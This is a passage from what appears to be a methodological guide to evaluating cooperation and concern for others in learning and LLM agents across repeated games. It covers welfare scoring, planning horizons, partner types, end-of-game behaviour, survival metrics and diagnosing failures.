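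The policy with the highest total welfare is not always the right standard. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, calculate the best and worst possible totals for each of their games and rescale every result to lie between 0 and 1. In one game, the players share a resource for 20 rounds. If everyone holds back, each gets 2 units a round and the stock stays full. If everyone extracts intensively from a full stock, each gets 4 units and the stock never recovers. Their formulas give these results:

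| What all players do | Total per player | Score | Stock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract intensively from round 1 | 4 | 0 | Empty |
| Hold back in every round | 40 | 0.95 | Full |
| Hold back for 19 rounds, then extract intensively | 42 | 1 | Empty |

Only a group that destroys the resource in the last round gets a perfect score. This is harmless if nobody needs the resource afterwards. Otherwise, the tester should use the second row as the standard, or add the value of the remaining stock to the total.

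### Varying foresight and concern separately

The next step is to test every combination of several horizons and several welfare weights. In the choice between a hot meal and a stove repair, suppose again that the meal also gives the agent 0.2. Without discounting, the agent chooses as follows:

| Welfare weight w | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Meal | Meal | Meal | Meal |
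| 0.2 | Meal | Meal | Meal | Meal |
| 0.5 | Meal | Meal | Meal | Repair |
| 1.5 | Meal | Meal | Repair | Repair |

A tester would conclude that foresight makes no difference if they varied only the horizon H with the weight w fixed at 0.2, or that concern makes no difference if they varied only w with H fixed at 2. The horizon at which the agent starts choosing the repair also depends on w, so a tester who reports the horizon necessary for the task must also give the weight. The tester must keep how randomly the agent acts the same throughout, so they can't divide its values by the horizon.

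The tester has to repeat the grid for each kind of partner. When two agents with equal concern played each other, Albarracin and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 increased mutual cooperation from 19.5% to 82.9% at a horizon of one step. Extending one agent's horizon to three steps at λ = 0.3 reduced mutual cooperation from 19.5% to 14.1%. Against tit-for-tat, however, extending the agent's horizon from one step to two doubled its cooperation at the same λ.

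Language models have no setting for w or H, so testers change the instructions instead. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) reminded models that the best choice in a single round may not give the highest total over the game. With this reminder, the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous partners and with exploitative ones grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. The reminder did not help Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's behaviour may therefore have been partly short-sighted, but the reminder also hints that defecting is a mistake. Telling models only that their score is the total over 30 rounds would test foresight more cleanly.

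The wording of instructions to care about others also needs testing. Willis and colleagues asked three language models to write strategies as programs, prompting them with four words for a caring attitude and four for a selfish one. In the resource game, all three models wrote strategies for "collective" that were closer to the selfish strategies than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". A tester who used only "collective" would have underestimated how much an instruction to care can change behaviour.

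### Choosing the partners

An agent that does well with one partner may have learned something that works only with that partner. The test should therefore include some partners that reciprocate, some that exploit the agent, some that ignore its moves and some that learn.

A partner who ignores the agent's moves helps testers detect concern, because a selfish planner has no reason to help such a partner. A reciprocating partner lets them check whether the agent has noticed that its own behaviour affects the partner's. Albarracin and colleagues measured how much more likely the agent thought its partner was to cooperate after the agent had cooperated than after it had defected. The difference was about 0.99 for tit-for-tat and at most 0.08 for the other fixed partners. If a tested agent's difference is close to 0 with tit-for-tat, its model of the partner needs correcting before testers draw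 conclusions about the agent's planning horizon.

To study exploitation, Jung and colleagues used partners that play "zero-determinant" strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Such a partner sets its probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. With the right probabilities, it can enforce a fixed linear relation between its own long-run score and the agent's, whatever the agent does. An extorting version takes more than its share of the gains from cooperation, and a generous version accepts less.

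Each game lasted 30 rounds, and each agent played 50 games against each of four such partners. Jung and colleagues calculated two differences:

- the agent's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extorting ones;
- its cooperation rate after both players cooperated minus its rate after it cooperated and the partner defected.

On the first measure, three reasoning models scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.02. Llama cooperated slightly more with extorting partners than with generous ones, and more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation (−0.28 on the second measure). Both players can do badly even when the score is high. Against extorting partners, the reasoning models' games ended up close to mutual defection, where each player gets 1 point a round. The tester should report both players' welfare next to these scores.

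With fixed partners, the tester can also calculate the best possible reply. Garrido-Merchán reduces a game against tit-for-tat to a problem with two states, one for each move the partner may make next. The tester can then compare an agent's discounted score with that of the best reply. For example, when γ = 0.6, a selfish agent's best reply is to alternate, which scores 7.81 points.

There is no such fixed standard when the partner changes its policy as it learns. The best available check is to pair the agent with learners from separate training runs, which can reveal habits that work only between agents that trained together. Albarracin and colleagues included a selfish partner that learned to predict the agent. It exploited a caring agent exactly as much as a selfish partner without this ability did. This tested learning only weakly, because defecting was already the partner's best option.

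The number of partners can matter as much as their type. In the resource game, strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of caring and selfish instructions. In groups of 64, they reached only half the possible score even when every strategy came from a caring instruction.

### Running past training and up to a known end

A test should last longer than the training episodes, and preferably until the partners' condition settles or repeats. Otherwise it can miss a slow decline. In the energy study's highest-scarcity condition, for example, a 12-round test that measured only the supply would have shown no problem. A longer run may also take the agent into states that never occurred in training, such as a worn-out battery or a partner in old age.

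A policy needs a separate test for how it acts near the end of an interaction. Zhu and colleagues prove that in a donation game with a known last step, a self-interested donor never gives. In the last step, giving would lower the donor's reward by c and could not affect any later reward, so the donor refuses. In the step before, its choice can't change that refusal, so it has no reason to give then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

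The proof assumes that the donor doesn't care about the recipient. A donor with welfare weight w gives in the last step whenever the recipient's weighted gain, w·b, is greater than c. The last step is therefore a good place to look for concern, since the agent can no longer expect anything in return.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models in games with a stated length of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% of the time through round 9, then never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, while GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round. Human players usually cooperate in 10–20% of final rounds. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not apply the reasoning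 that leads to defection.

Restraint can also fade before the last round. In one game from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent that had kept to a cooperative quantity of 3.75 chose 4.5 in round 9, then 5.25, the most profitable reply to 4.5, in the final round. A tester who removed only the last round from the results would have missed the start of this change.

To interpret such results, the tester has to know what the agent was told. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that compared language models' cooperation with the prediction for games in which the players know which round is last. The games lasted 15 rounds, but the length was never in the prompts, so that prediction did not apply.

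Even when a model is told the game's length, its choices may not depend on the current round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but its choices depended on the general description of the game rather than on how many rounds remained. Comparing round 5 of 5 with round 5 of 10, after the same earlier moves, would separate these explanations.

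A random ending is another useful condition. If a game has a 75% chance of stopping after each round, later rounds count only as much as they would with γ = 0.25, which is too little for grim trigger to make a selfish agent cooperate. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* quotes an OpenAI model that mentioned this 75% chance and cooperated anyway to build trust.

### Measuring more than the average

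Suppose two helpers look after similar partners for eight days. Each partner has a welfare score from 0 to 10. A score below 4 is unsafe, and a score below 2 is fatal.

- Partner A: 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5
- Partner B: 9, 8, 6, 3, 1, 3, 6, 8

| Measure | Partner A | Partner B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all eight days | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Lowest welfare | 5 | 1 |
| Days below the safe level | 0 | 3 |
| Survival | Yes | No, dies on day 5 |
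| Mean before death | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The means are equal only because the simulation let B recover from a fatal state. If the simulation instead stops when a partner dies and averages only the days before death, the helper that killed its partner gets the better score. A tester can avoid this by scoring every day after death as 0, which lowers B's mean to 3.25 if day 5 is also scored as 0.

An evaluation with several partners should report these figures for each one, or at least for the worst-off, because the group mean can stay high while the same member goes hungry every day.

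Survival also takes many runs to measure. If all partners survive ten runs, the chance of a death in each run could still plausibly be 26%, since that rate would produce ten runs without a death about 5% of the time. After 100 runs without a death, a 3% chance is still plausible by the same standard. When deaths are rare, the lowest welfare reached and the time spent below the safe level can show danger sooner, because near misses are more common than deaths.

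### What a cooperation rate measures

Many studies report how often agents cooperate rather than how their partners fare. Garrido-Merchán argues that in a repeated dilemma, the cooperation rate depends at least as much on three features of the set-up as on the learning algorithm: the agent's architecture, the discount factor, and whether the agents share a source of random numbers.

An agent's architecture determines which strategies it can use. An agent that can't remember earlier rounds cannot punish or reward anyone, so two such selfish agents can sustain only mutual defection. With one bit of memory, an agent can play grim trigger. The discount factor γ then determines whether the threat of punishment is strong enough. Grim trigger's threshold is 0.5, so the same algorithm may defect at γ = 0.4 and cooperate at γ = 0.6. A shared random signal, such as a coin flip that both agents can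 see, lets them coordinate in ways that separate coin flips would not.

This is a strong objection to comparing two algorithms that use different discount factors or memories. But it doesn't mean that the set-up determines the result. At γ = 0.6, mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both last, and which one the agents reach depends on how they learn and where they start. Garrido-Merchán accepts this, and describes the outcome as evidence about the algorithm and architecture together. A fair comparison would give both algorithms the same memory, signals and γ, and set γ high enough for cooperation to be stable.

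γ = 0.4 does not rule out all cooperation either, because the threshold of 0.5 is for cooperating in every round. Two selfish agents could take turns cooperating while the other defects, and punish any departure with permanent defection. The agent whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now and 5 in the next round, and continuing to take turns is worthwhile whenever γ is at least 0.25. Their cooperation rate would be 50%, and they could use the shared coin to decide who goes first.

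Concern moves the threshold as well. If both agents have a welfare weight w, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is worthwhile when

γ ≥ (2 − 3w)/(4 − w)

For w = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.37, so the agents can sustain cooperation at both 0.4 and 0.6. A study should therefore report the welfare weight along with its other conditions. The threshold doesn't apply when the partner can't respond.

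The argument also explains little of the variation between language models. Affonso gave all 25 models the same rules and a full history, yet their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. A discount factor written into the experiment cannot explain these differences, although the models may differ in how much weight they give to later rounds. The rates also changed greatly between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, so a designer who replaces a model should run the tests again.

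Even a fair comparison of cooperation rates can leave out the partners' welfare. In Willis and colleagues' resource game, the equations imply that the stock can last only if more than two thirds of the players hold back. If six out of ten do so every round, the cooperation rate stays at 60% while the stock falls to about 5% of its original size by round 20. In another of their games, the group avoids a disaster if half of the players contribute, and further contributions are wasted, so total welfare is lower when everyone contributes than when half do.

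### Tracing a failure to its cause

The same behaviour can have several causes, so the tester should change one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| No help at any horizon | No policy can help, the welfare weight is too low, or the agent's model is wrong | Run a planner with a correct model. If it succeeds, raise the agent's weight at a long horizon. If the agent still doesn't help, correct its model. |
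| Help only beyond a certain horizon | The benefit takes several steps to arrive, or the agent expects something in return | Use a partner who cannot respond. If help continues, the delay is the likely cause. If it stops, the agent was helping for the return. |
| Oversupply | The agent cannot observe the partner's need, or it earns a reward for giving itself | Show the agent the partner's true condition. If it still gives too much, examine its reward for helping a partner who needs nothing. |
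| Help that stops near the end | The agent has too little concern, or its objective leaves out the partner's welfare after the end | Add the partner's later welfare, multiplied by w, to the value of the final state. If help resumes, the objective was incomplete. If not, raise w. |
| Help that is exploited | The agent does not foresee the exploitation, or its fixed welfare weight makes giving worthwhile anyway | Compare the agent's forecasts with the partner's moves. Poor forecasts point to the partner model, and accurate ones to the weight. |
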